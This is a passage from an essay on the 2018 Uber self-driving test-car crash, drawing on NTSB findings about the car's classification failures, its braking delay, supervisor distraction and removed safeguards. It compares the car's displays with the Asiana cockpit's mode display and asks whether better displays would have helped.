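The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing.

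Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard or the supervisor took over. The design depended on her, but nothing alerted her when the second began. If the software then calculated that the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent a collision, it would only slow the car gradually.

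She had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement along it. The NTSB does not describe it as showing detected objects or a plan to steer around one.

### Would an earlier message have helped?

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same drive, the system sounded an alert because it was about to hand back control, and the supervisor took the wheel 3 seconds later. If she had needed 3 seconds again, an alert at the start of the braking delay would have come far too late. An alert 5.2 seconds before the crash, when the laser scanner first registered an unknown object, would have left her 2.2 seconds after taking over. The NTSB calculates that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, so she might just have stopped in time.

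This is a single response to a different kind of alert, and nobody knows how quickly she would have understood a warning about an object. At 5.2 seconds the software also predicted that the object would stay out of the car's path, so there was no reason for a warning. A car that sounded alerts for every unidentified object beside the road would sound them constantly, and its supervisor would probably learn to ignore them.

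An accurate display of the car's plan would have shown nothing unusual until 1.5 seconds before impact, because until then the plan was to continue along the route. That would have alarmed someone who was looking at the pedestrian. The NTSB estimates that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. But Uber expected its supervisors to step in only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive one might have spent part of that time waiting to find out whether the car would brake. If the display had shown her that the car had no plan to brake, she would have had no reason to wait.

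The car's movement could even have misled her. In the last few seconds it slowed slightly for a right turn on its route, from about 45 to 43 mph by the time the software registered an emergency. A supervisor who felt this could have thought the car was responding to the pedestrian. If she had seen the message "Slowing for right turn", she would have known that it was not.

None of this would have helped someone who wasn't looking. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her own phone distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

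### The safeguards that Uber had removed

The NTSB described prolonged distraction like hers as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself. The contributing causes include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of supervisors and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also include the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

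Until the autumn before the crash, in 2017, each Uber car carried a second person, who followed its path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber dropped this role after the tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person. In the NTSB's view, the second person had also helped watch for danger and reminded the driver of her duties. Alone, the driver had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. By making one task easier, the tablet gave Uber a reason to remove someone who could have spotted the danger. This case is a reason for caution about giving one supervisor more robots because the plan display is good.

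Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds and reports them to their managers. Uber also removed the delay on braking and kept Volvo's system on. None of these changes showed the people in the car more of what it planned to do.

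### What nobody can rerun

The two displays answered Wiener's three questions about equally badly.

| Question | Mode display in the Asiana cockpit | Tablet in the Uber car |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | "HOLD" | Route and movement |
| Why? | Not shown | Not shown |
| What will it do next? | Not shown | The route ahead, but no plan to steer or brake |

The investigations don't support the claim that better answers would have saved four lives. Investigators can, however, simulate how a machine would have behaved. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its own automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber found in a simulation that its later software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. For Asiana, one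 investigator said that if the crew had re-engaged the autothrottle properly, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

Investigators can't rerun an accident with the same supervisor and a different display, so the effect of a better display is much harder to estimate than that of better brakes. It is therefore risky to read much into an official list of causes. A display may be missing from the list because it didn't matter, or because nobody could measure how much it mattered.

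Explanations of accidents can put too much blame on the operator or on the display. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a common pattern in which organisations blame a failure on the people closest to it and treat the rest of the system as sound. Both of the NTSB's statements of probable cause begin with what the person or crew in charge did, though they go on to the companies and the design. Someone who studies displays can make the opposite mistake, because in hindsight they can always think of a message that would have helped.

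One way to guard against hindsight is to ask whether the machine had the data to produce the message at the time. The aircraft's computers could have displayed "Autothrottle will not hold 137 knots", because they had both the mode and the selected speed. Uber's software could not have displayed "Pedestrian crossing", because it never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. It could have displayed "Unidentified object in the next lane, no braking planned", but the same message would have appeared for many harmless objects. A better display is therefore easier to defend for the aircraft than for the car.

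Accident reports also leave out the occasions when someone intervened and no accident followed. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving cars driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. These figures don't show how often supervisors prevented a collision, or whether they could foresee what the car was about to do.

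Uber had a way to collect part of that information. After a supervisor took over, the tablet showed two icons for 10 seconds to let her mark the event as potentially hazardous or as merely odd behaviour by the car. A company with a fleet of warehouse robots could do the same and also ask, "Did you know what the robot was going to do?" A few months of answers would identify surprises that ended harmlessly, as the survey of 737 pilots did. The company could also compare the answers from before and after it changed the display.
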